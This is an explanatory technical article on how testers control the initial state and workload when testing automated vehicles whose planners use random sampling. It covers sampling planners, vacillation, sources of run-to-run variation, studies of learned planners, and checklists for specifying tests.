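# Controlling the initial state and workload in tests of automated vehicles with randomised planners

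## What it means to control a test of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that together perceive the surroundings, plan a path and drive without a human driver. Manufacturers test these vehicles in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for such systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use all three kinds of test to show that their design is sound, and the test environments must themselves meet credibility criteria.

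Many tests aim to show how the vehicle handles a particular situation. That situation can be difficult to create because the vehicle under test (the automated vehicle whose behaviour the tester is examining) chooses its own path and speed.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Testers want to see a vehicle drive through a narrow alley, but a wide road leads to the same place. The vehicle's planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the path and speed, favours the wide road, so the vehicle takes it. The vehicle has done nothing wrong, but the testers have not seen how it handles the alley. Repeating the run may not help. If the planner draws its candidate paths at random, the vehicle might enter the alley on a later attempt without the testers knowing why.

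With a human driver the problem hardly exists, since the tester can ask the driver to take the alley. Test tracks also use driving robots, which turn the wheel and press the pedals of a conventional car with great precision. A purpose-built automated vehicle may have no wheel or pedals for a robot to operate. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International points out that its software is designed to get from A to B safely and comfortably, not to follow a tester's line.

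### Controllability, initial state and workload

Knowing roughly how the driving software works helps show where the tester loses control. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019), a survey of simulation tools for an aviation readership, divides the software into a few main parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and distances. Localisation compares the lidar data with a stored map to find the vehicle's position to within centimetres. Planning predicts how the surrounding cars and pedestrians will move, works out which paths are open, scores each one and selects the best. Control turns the selected path into steering, acceleration and braking commands, and corrects them using feedback from the vehicle.

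The planner eliminates the alley when it compares costs. A tester who supplies only a starting point and a destination does not control that comparison.

Controllability is the tester's ability to set the initial state and the workload of the system under test. Fadaie defines it in nearly these words and credits the definition to Koopman and Wagner's *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018). The system under test may be the whole vehicle or the planner alone.

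The initial state is the complete state of the vehicle, its software and its surroundings when the test begins. It includes the vehicle's position and speed, as well as what the software holds in memory, such as the objects it is tracking, the path it has selected and the current state of its random number generator. Two vehicles that start in the same position can differ in everything their software holds in memory.

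The workload is the set of demands placed on the system during the run: the route, the traffic, the events, the sensor data and the computing load. Engineers use the word here much as they would for a computer. The same literature also uses it for a driver's mental load, which is a separate matter. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving technology, lists decreased driver workload among the benefits of automation.

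Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a similar division into symbols. Let q_i be the state of the vehicle under test at step i, and s_i the state of the other moving objects at that step. Then:

- a test case is (q_0, s_0, s_1, …, s_n);
- the vehicle's response is q_0, q_1, …, q_n;
- the scenario that results is the sequence of pairs (q_0, s_0), (q_1, s_1), …, (q_n, s_n).

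The tester supplies q_0 and every s, and the vehicle supplies q_1 onwards. The alley is awkward because the vehicle drives into it during q_1 to q_n, so the testers are trying to specify part of the response. A cyclist who crosses the road is at least part of what the tester supplies, although the cyclist still has to arrive when the vehicle does. Unlike the definition in words, the notation has no obvious place for an overloaded processor or a noisy camera, both of which belong to the workload.

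### Observability

Observability is the tester's ability to see enough of the system's state to tell whether, and why, a test passed. Without it, setting up the right situation is of limited use, because the tester cannot see how the vehicle interpreted that situation.

Testers need to know why a vehicle passed a test, because it can pass by luck. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a vehicle that misses a pedestrian. The software may have detected the pedestrian and steered clear, or a random path planner may have happened to pick a path that did not cross the pedestrian's, without the software detecting anyone. The two runs look identical to an outside observer. Fadaie, quoting Koopman and Wagner, adds that such a vehicle might hit the obstacle on the next run, or 2,000 runs later. If a vehicle cannot detect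 an obstacle and hits it, on average, once in 2,000 runs, it has a 95% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision (0.9995^100 ≈ 0.95), so a tester who records only collisions would very probably call it safe.

Testers can address this by recording what the software does internally. In the alley, they can log how far away the software first detected the walls, what width it estimated, and which paths it rejected. Koopman and Wagner (2018) recommend building "observability points" into the architecture for this purpose, particularly where machine learning has left the design implicit in training data.

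Better control of a test can partly make up for the lack of a log. Li and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it cross without slowing. It passes the test, but so would a vehicle that ignored traffic lights. A tester who can set the initial distance and the timing of the light can make the light change while the vehicle still has room to stop. The vehicle's outward behaviour then shows whether it responds to the light.

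Controlling a test also requires observing the system's state. According to the University of York, one obstacle to testing these systems is that engineers may be unable to determine which state a system was in when it failed, because the system is too complex or too opaque. Such a failure is very hard to reproduce because engineers cannot restore an initial state they did not record.

### Two other things called controllability

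Readers from the car industry will know the word "control" from ISO 26262, its standard for functional safety (protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems). Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, calls the standard widely adopted but notes that its relevance to highly automated vehicles is disputed. Engineers who apply it rate each hazard for the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how readily the driver or other people involved could avert the harm. The standard calls this last rating "controllability", and it runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development and testing must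 be.

Without a driver, it is unclear what this scale measures. Koopman and Wagner, in their slides on the 2016 work, ask what controllability rating to assign for full autonomy. The cautious answer is C3 for every hazard, because no driver is there to intervene. That rating doesn't measure how well a tester can set up a run, so a driverless shuttle could be rated C3 throughout and still be easy to test.

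In control theory, which has an older use of the term, a system is controllable if some input can carry it from any state to any other in finite time. For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is a state with n components and u is the input, this holds exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] has rank n. A car is controllable in the general sense, since a patient driver can use the steering wheel and pedals to get it into any parking space that is large enough, facing either way. But controllability only guarantees that a suitable input exists, and in an automated vehicle the ADS supplies the input. The tester may therefore be unable to get the vehicle into the alley even when the vehicle can easily drive there.

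### Why testers choose scenarios at all

Forcing vehicles into alleys would be unnecessary if enough vehicles could be driven on ordinary roads for long enough, because everything that can happen there would eventually happen. Koopman and Wagner's 2016 paper contains a short calculation of how long that would take.

A fleet of a million vehicles, each driven one hour a day, accumulates 10^6 hours of driving daily. If society will tolerate one catastrophic failure in the fleet every 1,000 days, the vehicles must average 10^6 × 1,000 = 10^9 hours between catastrophic failures. To check this by driving, testers need at least a billion hours, which would take one vehicle running day and night about 114,000 years.

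A billion hours is also the bare minimum. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, a fleet that fails twice as often as the target still has a 14% chance (e^−2) of completing a billion hours without a failure. To claim the target with 95% confidence, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, because e^−3 is about 0.05. After a substantial change to the software, testers arguably have to start counting hours from zero again.

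A target of a billion hours between failures may be too strict, since it is far higher than human drivers achieve. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is equivalent, at 25 miles an hour, to one death in a little under four million hours of driving. The comparison is inexact, because the target counts failures of the vehicle and the human figure counts deaths from any cause on the road. A target based on human performance would require less driving, but still years of it. Fadaie reproduces estimates from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that a fleet must cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. Showing that they are 20% better takes 11 billion miles. RAND assumed 100 vehicles driving without pause at 25 miles an hour, which would need 12.5 years for the smaller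 distance and 500 for the larger. A fleet of 5,000 would cut the 500 years to ten, which is still a long time to spend testing one version of the software.

A further objection to waiting, and the decisive one for the alley, is that ordinary mileage samples the situations that the vehicle's own planner leads it into. If the planner avoids alleys, a billion hours of driving may contain almost none. This gap in the evidence goes unnoticed until roadworks close the wide road and the vehicle has to use an alley.

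Testers therefore use scenario-based testing, in which they choose a situation and then try to produce it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe it as a more efficient alternative to counting miles, because it concentrates on high-risk situations. They also warn that basic questions remain open, including when a tester may stop and how much risk is left afterwards. Another drawback is that the chosen scenarios include only situations the testers thought of, whereas miles on public roads are at least a sample of real driving.

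### From a description to a test that can run

To turn "the vehicle drives through a narrow alley" into a test, testers must specify how narrow the alley is, which end the vehicle enters from, how fast it drives and what the lighting is. Testers commonly distinguish three levels of detail, and the SafeAV handbook published by Roboticlab.eu describes one overtaking manoeuvre at all three.

A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary language, such as "the vehicle under test overtakes a slower vehicle ahead". A logical scenario adds parameter ranges, such as 20–40 km/h for the vehicle under test, 5–20 km/h for the lead vehicle, and 10–40 m for the initial gap between them. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one fixed value so that it can be run. For example, the vehicle under test travels at 30 km/h and the lead vehicle at 10 km/h, with an initial gap of 20 m, in dry daylight.

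One logical scenario can include very different tests. With the concrete values above, the vehicle gains on the one ahead at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and if neither changes speed they collide after 3.6 seconds. With the harshest values in the ranges (40 km/h behind 5 km/h, with 10 m between them), they collide after about one second. If the vehicle's brakes take half a second to act and it has no room to swerve, it must slow at roughly 9 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which is about as much as tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for failing a vehicle because it did not do something its brakes and tyres made impossible, and they regard this as a common fault of methods that only search for extreme situations.

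Software can generate concrete scenarios in bulk. Fadaie describes how Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, simulated thousands of variants of one difficult left turn in Mesa, Arizona, by changing the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the traffic lights.

However, specifying a concrete scenario does not ensure that it occurs in the test. In the overtaking example, the tester can set the lead vehicle's speed to 10 km/h, provided that vehicle follows instructions, but the planner of the vehicle under test sets its own speed. If it drives at 33 km/h instead of the specified 30 km/h, the time to contact falls from 3.6 seconds to 3.1, and the tester has run a slightly different scenario from the one intended.

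### Where the test takes place

The test setting determines how much of a concrete scenario the tester can impose. Li and colleagues rank three settings by controllability, with public roads lowest, closed courses in the middle and simulation highest. A unit test, which exercises a single software module by itself, gives the tester even more control than simulation.

| Setting | What the tester can set | What escapes the tester |
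|---|---|---|
| Unit test of the planner | Every input: map, obstacles, own speed, time allowed, random numbers | Very little, though the real vehicle might never produce such inputs |
| Simulation of the whole system | Road layout, weather, starting positions, behaviour of other road users | The path and speed the planner chooses |
| Test track | Road layout, starting position within a tolerance, dummy cars and pedestrians | Weather and light, small physical variations, the path and speed the planner chooses |
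| Public road | The route, the time of day | Nearly everything else, including all other traffic |

People disagree about how controllable test tracks are mostly because they compare them with different things. The SafeAV handbook names controllability as the strength of a test track, since testers can repeat a manoeuvre under defined conditions. Another page from the same publisher, Roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, lists limited controllability and observability as weaknesses of physical testing, including on test tracks. Both are right, because a track gives testers more control than a city street but less than a simulator, where they can start rain at will and simulated pedestrians don't depend on batteries.

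The test settings that offer the most control tend to include the least of the vehicle. According to the Roboticlab.eu handbook, a planner can be correct as a module and still produce dangerous motion if it receives out-of-date information or if the controller cannot physically follow the path. Unit tests of the planner alone will not reveal either fault. Simulators also leave out parts of the problem. When Fadaie surveyed the industry, the simulators at Waymo and Uber lacked realistic graphics, and Waymo's did not cover perception. A tester using a simulator without perception can place a pedestrian exactly, but cannot learn whether the cameras would have detected the pedestrian.

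Li and colleagues' ranking also concerns control over the surroundings. The order is less clear for control over the vehicle's own path. In a simulator, the tester can build the alley to the centimetre, choose the time of day and park a van halfway down, but the simulated vehicle still takes the wide road, as the real one did. In a unit test, the tester can bypass the planner and give the control software a ready-made path through the alley. That would show whether the vehicle can steer between the walls, but not whether its planner would find a safe way through.

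## Why a randomised planner drives the same test differently

A planner that could compare every possible path would choose the same one each time it faced the same scene, but none can, because a car can take up infinitely many positions and headings on even a short stretch of road. Some planners therefore search a fixed grid laid over the road, while a randomised planner draws positions at random and tries to join them into a path. According to the review *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020), random sampling outperforms graph search on many problems, but its guarantees are only probabilistic and depend on the distribution the samples come from. Because the positions are drawn at random, two test runs from the same starting line can end on different streets.

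### Roadmaps and random trees

*Advancing Robot Autonomy for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023) traces the probabilistic roadmap, a two-stage planner, to Kavraki and colleagues. The planner first places random positions on the map, discards any where the vehicle would overlap an obstacle, and joins neighbouring positions if the path between them is clear. It then runs an ordinary graph search over this network to find the best route from start to goal. If no position lands in the alley, the network has no connection there, and the search cannot return a route through the alley even if that route would have been the best.

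The planner can reuse a roadmap for many journeys over the same ground. Runs that use the same stored roadmap share its random draws, so runs differ only if the planner builds a new roadmap.

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows from the vehicle's current position. *A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning* (2022) describes a version in which the planner draws a random point, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and extends the tree a short distance from there towards the new point. The planner discards extensions that would hit an obstacle and repeats the process until a branch reaches the goal. Because new branches grow from old ones, early draws matter more than late ones. If the first few branches head down the wide road, many later points will attach to those branches.

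More computing time does not necessarily fix this. In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) proved that, under mild conditions, widely used sampling planners converge to a suboptimal path, however many samples they draw. They also introduced two variants, PRM* and RRT*, whose solution quality converges to the optimum as the number of samples grows without limit. RRT* achieves this by reconnecting parts of the tree whenever a new sample offers a better route. With unlimited time, these variants would largely remove the effect of random sampling, but a planner in traffic has only a fraction of a second.

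At least one road vehicle has raced with a random tree. Talos was a Land Rover LR3 that a team from MIT entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's race for driverless vehicles among other traffic. Six vehicles completed the course, and Talos came fourth. Its planner worked as follows:

1. It drew a random point as a target for the steering controller. The draws were not uniform: the planner concentrated them where a useful manoeuvre was likely to go, such as ahead and then behind for a three-point turn.
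2. It simulated how the car and its controller would drive towards that point.
3. It compared the simulated path with a map of drivable ground and discarded the path if it ran into a forbidden area.
4. It added a surviving path to the tree. Every branch had to end with the car at a standstill, so that a safe stop was always available.
5. It repeated these steps until its time ran out.
6. It chose the branch with the lowest cost, which was the time needed to reach the goal plus a penalty for passing close to obstacles and lane edges.
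7. It checked that branch against the latest map, cut away any part that had become blocked, and sent the best remaining path to the controller.

Talos sent out a plan ten times a second. The fifth step matters most for repeatability because the planner stopped at a time limit rather than after a fixed number of random samples.

### How often the planner finds the alley

In their slides, Koopman and Wagner reduce a randomised path planner to two steps, generating solutions at random and then picking the one with the best score. That simplification is enough to estimate how often the vehicle takes the alley.

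Suppose that this time the alley is the cheaper route, so the planner takes it whenever it finds it. Each candidate path goes through the alley with probability p = 0.01. The probability that one candidate misses the alley is 1 − p, and the probability that N independent candidates all miss it is (1 − p)^N. The planner therefore finds the alley with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 100 candidates this is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. To reach 99% the planner needs 459.

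A value of 1% is plausible for a tight gap. In an alley 3 m wide, the centre of a vehicle 2 m wide has to stay within a strip 1 m wide. If the alley is 20 m long and the planner scatters points evenly over 2,000 square metres, about one point in a hundred lands in that strip. The formula is only a rough guide to a random tree, whose candidates are not independent, because once one branch reaches the mouth of the alley, later branches can grow from it into the alley.

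Now suppose the street is crowded, and tracking the pedestrians takes up half the processor time the planner would otherwise have. N falls from 300 to 150, and the chance of finding the better route through the alley falls from 95% to 78%. The pedestrians can change the route even if they are nowhere near the alley, because tracking them adds to the workload. Fixing the seed (the number that determines the sequence of random draws) does not remove this effect, because the planner gets through only the first half of the same sequence.

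The value of p can also change while the vehicle stands still. Talos normally kept 30 cm clear of obstacles, but reduced this margin to 15 cm after 10 seconds without progress and to zero after 20. In the example alley, a 30 cm margin at each wall leaves a strip 40 cm wide, so p is 0.004 and the planner finds the alley with 300 candidates 70% of the time. This rises to 88% after 10 seconds of waiting and 95% after 20. A tester who parks the vehicle at the same mark for each run, but waits longer before starting some of them, could change the result if the timer is already running.

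### Replanning and vacillation

A vehicle that approaches the alley for five seconds and replans ten times a second makes 50 plans, rather than the single plan considered so far. If each plan starts from fresh draws with N = 300, the chance that all 50 include the alley is 8%. Two successive plans differ in whether they include the alley with probability 2 × 0.951 × 0.049, or about 9%, so the vehicle changes its route four or five times on average during the approach. With N = 150, it changes its route about 17 times.

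This is vacillation, where the vehicle starts to turn into the alley, straightens up and turns in again. The outcome of the run depends on which plan happens to be current at the last point where the vehicle can still turn. Each change of plan also affects the next choice. A vehicle that has drifted towards the wide road meets the alley at a worse angle, so the planner is less likely to sample a feasible path through it.

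One way to reduce vacillation is to keep the usable part of the tree from one plan to the next, as Talos did, so that draws accumulate. In the example, two rounds of 300 draws have a 99.8% chance of finding the alley. Another way is to penalise departures from the previous plan, so that the planner switches only when a new plan is clearly better. Both methods add to the initial state, because the route now depends on the tree or plan carried over from before the test began.

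A planner can switch back and forth between plans without any random draws. During a qualifying trial for the 2007 race, Talos met a blocked road and turned round. It then got stuck during a second three-point turn, partly because its estimate of the lane's position was wrong. It recovered, but a timer measuring lack of progress ran out just as it was driving out of the turn, so the software marked the new route as blocked and went back to the original one. Talos drove over kerbs and behind the officials' observation tent to get round the blockage, and the officials intervened.

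Planners that learn from recorded driving have the same difficulty. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduces a measure of how well successive predictions agree and presents MomAD, a system that matches candidate paths to earlier ones by their Hausdorff distance (the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other). Its successor, *MomADv2* (2026), reduces the average inconsistency by 6.6% relative to MomAD on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. This modest gain is weak evidence of how much less a vehicle would weave on a road, because the vehicle in a recording does not respond to the planner's changes of plan.

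### Four sources of variation

Many production planners make no random draws. They search a fixed set of paths, solve an optimisation problem or follow hand-written rules, and they produce the same path from the same input. Vehicles with these planners can still drive the same test differently, because random draws are only one of four sources of variation.

**Random draws**, the source that the alley calculation describes, can also occur outside the planner. Skynet, the Cornell University vehicle that collided with Talos in the 2007 race, found its route with A*, a graph search that involves no chance, and then adjusted a rough path to fit the lane and the obstacles. Its obstacle tracker, however, used random sampling to decide which sensor readings belonged to which obstacle, so a tester who examined only the planner would have missed this source of randomness.

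**Timing and processor load** affect every kind of planner. They determine how many candidates a planner can consider before its deadline and how old its information is. Talos's obstacle tracker ran 15 times a second and its planner sent out plans 10 times a second. Depending on how the two cycles lined up, the newest list of obstacles could be up to 67 milliseconds old, even before any processing delay. At its top speed of 25 miles an hour, Talos travelled 75 cm in that time.

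**Sensor noise** gives the planner a slightly different scene on each run. If the laser scanner makes the 3 m alley appear 20 cm narrower, the usable strip shrinks to 80 cm, and the chance that at least one of 300 candidates lands in it drops from 95% to 91%. A planner without random draws responds more abruptly. If it accepts any gap above 2.8 m, it still accepts the alley when it appears 10 cm too narrow, but rejects it at 25 cm. Some perception errors are much larger. When Talos's cameras lost or regained the lane markings, its lane estimate could jump by more than a metre.

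**Amplification of small differences in the start** turns a slight variation into a different run, often where the software applies a threshold. For example, Talos waited 10 seconds behind a stationary vehicle before it considered overtaking. If the vehicle moved off after 9.9 seconds, Talos followed it, but after 10.1 seconds Talos might already have pulled into the opposite lane. Amplification can enlarge an error of a few centimetres in the starting position, or any of the small differences that the first three sources introduce throughout a run.

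In their slides, Koopman and Wagner distinguish the first source from the last. Careful control of the random number generator may make a randomised planner's behaviour repeatable in a unit test. But a complete system is generally sensitive to its initial conditions, and they judge that reproducing a test on a real system can be "essentially impossible".

### Whether a decision survives a trivial change to the scene

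*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, International Conference on Software Engineering, 2025) measured how easily an irrelevant change alters a vehicle's path. The team tested Apollo 7.0, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, in Apollo's own simulator. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, which ruled out sensor noise.

The experiment started from six ordinary situations, including a left turn, a U-turn and a crossing at a junction. In each one, the researchers confirmed by hand that Apollo took the best path. Their program then added traffic cones or other vehicles in places where these objects should not affect that path. To check this, the researchers replayed the original path in the altered scenes, and the vehicle could still complete its task in 97.9% of them.

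To decide whether Apollo had changed its path, the program divided the map into squares with sides of 2 m. Let A be the set of squares that the original path crossed and B the set that the new path crossed. The program treated the decision as unchanged if

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| > 0.6,

that is, if the squares common to both paths made up more than 60% of all the squares that either path crossed. This tolerates a little weaving within a lane. The program ignored runs that ended in a collision or another failure, since other tools already look for those.

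Each search lasted four hours, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. On average, the six searches together found 63.9 scenes in which Apollo abandoned the best path. The best of nine comparison methods, which placed objects at random under the same restrictions, found 35.4. The researchers then reviewed the scenes and kept only those in which they all agreed that the new path was worse. This left 38.7 for the guided search and 20.9 for random placement. The share of scenes they confirmed varied widely between situations. They confirmed all nine when the vehicle was following a lane, but only 1.1 of 5.8 in another situation.

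A scene took a little over 70 seconds to process, so six four-hour searches covered between 1,100 and 1,200 scenes. Random placement of supposedly irrelevant objects changed Apollo's path in about 3% of scenes, or just under 2% counting only confirmed cases. The guided search raised the 3% figure to almost 6%, but it was designed to find such changes, so its rate does not indicate how often the problem would occur by chance.

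Misjudged space was the main cause. In 29% of cases Apollo overestimated how much of a lane an obstacle at its edge blocked, and in 28% it misjudged the gap between two obstacles. In one scene, two objects stood near the exit of a junction without blocking it. Apollo treated a 3.5 m wide lane as impassable for a 2.1 m wide vehicle and took a worse path from the next lane. None of the six causes the researchers identified involves random draws.

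The study is good evidence that a small difference can change a decision even with perfect perception, but weaker evidence about repeatability, because the researchers changed the scene instead of repeating it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's execution is not fully deterministic, so they ran everything ten times. Their tables include no figure for repeated runs of unchanged scenes, so some of the changed paths may be ordinary variation between runs.

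### Which learned planners draw at random

Most new research planners are neural networks, and they differ in how much randomness they use. *DriveFine* (2026) and *LAD-Drive* (2026) survey the main designs, which fall roughly into the following families.

| Design | How it produces a path | Does chance enter while driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The network computes a single path directly | No |
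| Scoring a set of candidate paths | The network scores each candidate, and the planner takes the best | No, if the candidates are fixed and the planner always takes the top score |
| Diffusion | The network starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a path remains | Yes, unless the engineers fix the noise |
| Flow matching | The network moves a random starting point step by step towards a realistic path | Yes, through the starting point |
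| Token generation | The network writes the path as a series of symbols, one after another | Only if it draws each symbol instead of taking the most probable |

Some designs fall between these families. *LAD-Drive* describes one of them, DiffusionDrive, as starting from typical paths learned in training instead of from pure noise, so its output depends less on chance.

Engineers accept randomness because there is often more than one good way to drive. *ChainFlow-VLA* (2026) criticises regression planners for their limited range of behaviour, and diffusion planners for sometimes failing to produce stable, physically consistent paths over longer distances. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that conventional learned controllers usually execute the average of their distribution, while diffusion models depend on a random start and can vary noticeably from run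 to run. It says this variation could erode safety margins in tasks such as steering and braking, and suggests fixed starting seeds as one remedy.

Suppose a token-generating planner gives a 52% probability to the symbol that leads to the wide road and 48% to the one that leads to the alley. If it draws the symbol at random, it enters the alley on 48% of runs. If it always takes the more probable symbol, it never enters the alley, and the test looks perfectly repeatable. But a little sensor noise could make the alley's symbol the more probable one and send the vehicle there.

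*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion planner that follows much the same steps as Talos. The planner generates two, four or eight candidates, each from its own sample of noise, and discards those that leave the drivable area or lead to an immediate collision. It scores the rest, commits to one and feeds that choice into the next round of planning. With eight candidates, a path with a 1% chance of being generated each time would appear in only about 8% of planning rounds. However, a trained network concentrates its candidates on paths that resemble human driving, so a sensible route should be far more likely to appear than under uniform sampling.

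A planner can find a good path and still not choose it, but the alley calculation assumed that it always would. When Pei and colleagues improved the candidate paths but kept the same selection method, the average score of the best candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while the score of the chosen path fell from 89.82 to 89.64. If a test log records only the chosen path, testers cannot tell whether the planner never found the alley or found it and rejected it.

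Published evaluations differ in how they treat chance. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) ran two planners that sample, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, four times on each scenario, and a deterministic planner once. Other work reports results from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on recorded scenes:

- *Auto-JEPA* (2026) gives the result of a single deterministic evaluation.
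- *CLOVER* (2026) ranks 64 candidate paths per scene, yet describes the evaluation as deterministic once training is complete. Three separately trained versions differed by less than 0.02 points.
- *SUV* (2026) repeated its evaluation six times with the same trained network and the same seed, and obtained 90.84 every time.
- *DRIFT* (2026) changed the seed. Over ten seeds, its average score ranged only from 89.48 to 89.64.

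The average score in *DRIFT* hardly changes with the random draws, but an average over many scenes can hide large changes in a few. Ten values from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so the average here has a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. NAVSIM's test set contains 12,146 scenes. The average would vary by the same amount if 160 scenes each independently scored 0 or 100 with equal probability and the scores in all the others never changed. A tester who cares about one particular alley therefore needs to know how much the score there changes with the random draws.

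NAVSIM also leaves out most of the amplification because it scores one planned path per scene, so the vehicle never has to replan from wherever its last decision took it. Runs are harder to repeat in closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle does have to replan. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving systems in the simulator CARLA and found that even a fixed seed did not reproduce a run. They therefore treat each run as a separate random trial and estimate the probability that a vehicle will attempt a manoeuvre.

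One of their tests closely resembles the alley. Two parked cars leave a corridor between them, which the researchers narrowed in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. For each system they plotted the probability that it would try to drive through against the width x, and fitted the curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))).

Here x* is the width at which the vehicle attempts the gap on half of its runs, and β describes how sharply its behaviour changes around that width. Identical set-ups give mixed results near x*, but the vehicle nearly always makes the same decision when the width is well away from it.

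Random sampling does not by itself make a decision unpredictable. BridgeDrive, which uses a form of diffusion, tried to drive through at every width. It made contact with the parked cars in all 12 runs where the researchers had classed the corridor as too narrow. TFv6, another learned system, stopped in all 12.

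## Specifying the initial state and the workload

When two runs of a test differ, the tester needs to know whether the vehicle behaved differently in the same test or the tests themselves differed. A written specification of the initial state and the workload lets the tester distinguish the two cases.

Test conditions can be harder to produce than to specify. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. Eleven of them said that it is difficult to bring about the test conditions, such as a traffic situation or an internal state of the vehicle's software. One expert pointed out that the vehicle may actively try to avoid the situation. Another said that a test driver can no longer make a cut-in a little closer, because the vehicle is in control. The researchers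 knew of hardly any published work on the problem. Thirteen people are too few to represent the industry, but the agreement among 11 of them suggests that the problem is common.

A tester can write the specification in six steps:

1. Write down the question that the test should answer, in a form that allows a yes or a no.
2. Choose the event that starts the test, since it divides the initial state from the workload.
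3. Go through the two checklists below and decide which entries to impose, which only to record, and which to ignore.
4. Give each imposed entry a value, a tolerance and a way of measuring it.
5. Calculate whether a vehicle with these brakes and tyres could respond safely, and change the values if it could not.
6. Choose the event that ends the test and the condition for passing.

The second step needs care because testers do not share a convention for it. One of Beringhoff's experts wanted a common definition of where a scenario starts and ends. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which laboratories use to rate emergency braking in cars with a human driver, normally starts a test four seconds before the car would hit the target. In crossing scenarios, the test starts half a second after the target has finished accelerating.

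### The initial state in four layers

| Layer | What to specify | How to set it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | Position, heading, speed, load, tyres, brake condition | Marked start, ballast, run-up of fixed length | Satellite positioning and motion sensors |
| Other road users | Type, appearance, position, speed, heading, whether the vehicle can see them | Test targets (remotely driven dummies) or simulated road users | Each target's own log, on the same clock as the vehicle's |
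| Road, weather and light | Layout, markings, slope, grip, rain, wind, temperature, brightness, direction of the sun | Choice of track and time of day, or simulator settings | Friction test, weather station, light meter |
| Hidden software state | Software and map versions, object tracks, estimated position, previous plan, mission, mode, random generator | Run-in, warm start or snapshot | Internal log or copy of the memory |

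The first three layers also appear in ordinary car testing. For daylight tests, Euro NCAP requires a dry track, a temperature between 5 and 40 °C, wind below 10 metres per second and more than 2,000 lux of natural light. Laboratories may not run tests towards or away from direct sun. They must also keep 5 metres on each side of the car's path clear of objects that could disturb its sensors.

An outside observer cannot see the fourth layer. It includes at least the following:

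- Object tracks: software that has followed a pedestrian for three seconds has a good estimate of her speed. Software that has only just detected her does not.
- Localisation: if the estimated position is 20 cm too far left, a vehicle that aims for the middle of the lane drives 20 cm too far right.
- The previous plan, which many planners use as the starting point for the next one.
- The mission: a vehicle that has to turn right after the test area may move to the right within it.
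- The mode: after a minor fault, the software may limit its speed until somebody resets it.
- The random number generator: the next draw depends on the seed and on how many draws the software has already made.
- Timers and remembered events, such as Talos's count of the seconds without progress or its record of a blocked road.

### Why two runs that look alike can differ

Even a very simple controller has hidden state. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, simulated several cruise controllers that keep a car at a target speed or a safe distance. One of them calculates the force at the wheels, apart from a term that offsets drag, as

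F = −600 (v − v_target) − 200 e,

where e is the sum of the differences v − v_target over all time steps so far. Suppose a car has spent ten time steps 0.5 m/s below its target, so that e = −5. When it reaches the target speed, the first term is zero, but the second still adds 1,000 newtons. In the study's 1,462 kg car, that is an acceleration of 0.68 m/s². A second car at the same speed and the same distance from the car ahead, but with e = 0, holds its speed. From the side of the track the two cars look identical until one of them accelerates.

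A complete ADS has a far larger memory, and testers have three main ways of dealing with it.

The first is a run-in period, in which the vehicle drives under fixed conditions until its memory has settled. Many errors fade at a steady rate. If a localisation error shrinks with a time constant of 10 seconds, an initial error of 50 cm falls to about 3 mm after 50 seconds, since e^−5 is about 0.007. Sums, counters and remembered roadblocks do not fade, so the tester has to find them in the log and reset them. Even after a run-in, the memory is similar from run to run but never identical.

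Euro NCAP's protocol includes a run-in for ordinary cars. A manufacturer can ask the laboratory to drive a new car for up to 100 km among other traffic and roadside objects to "calibrate" its sensors. The laboratory also conditions the brakes and tyres, and may make up to ten runs at low speed to confirm that the system works.

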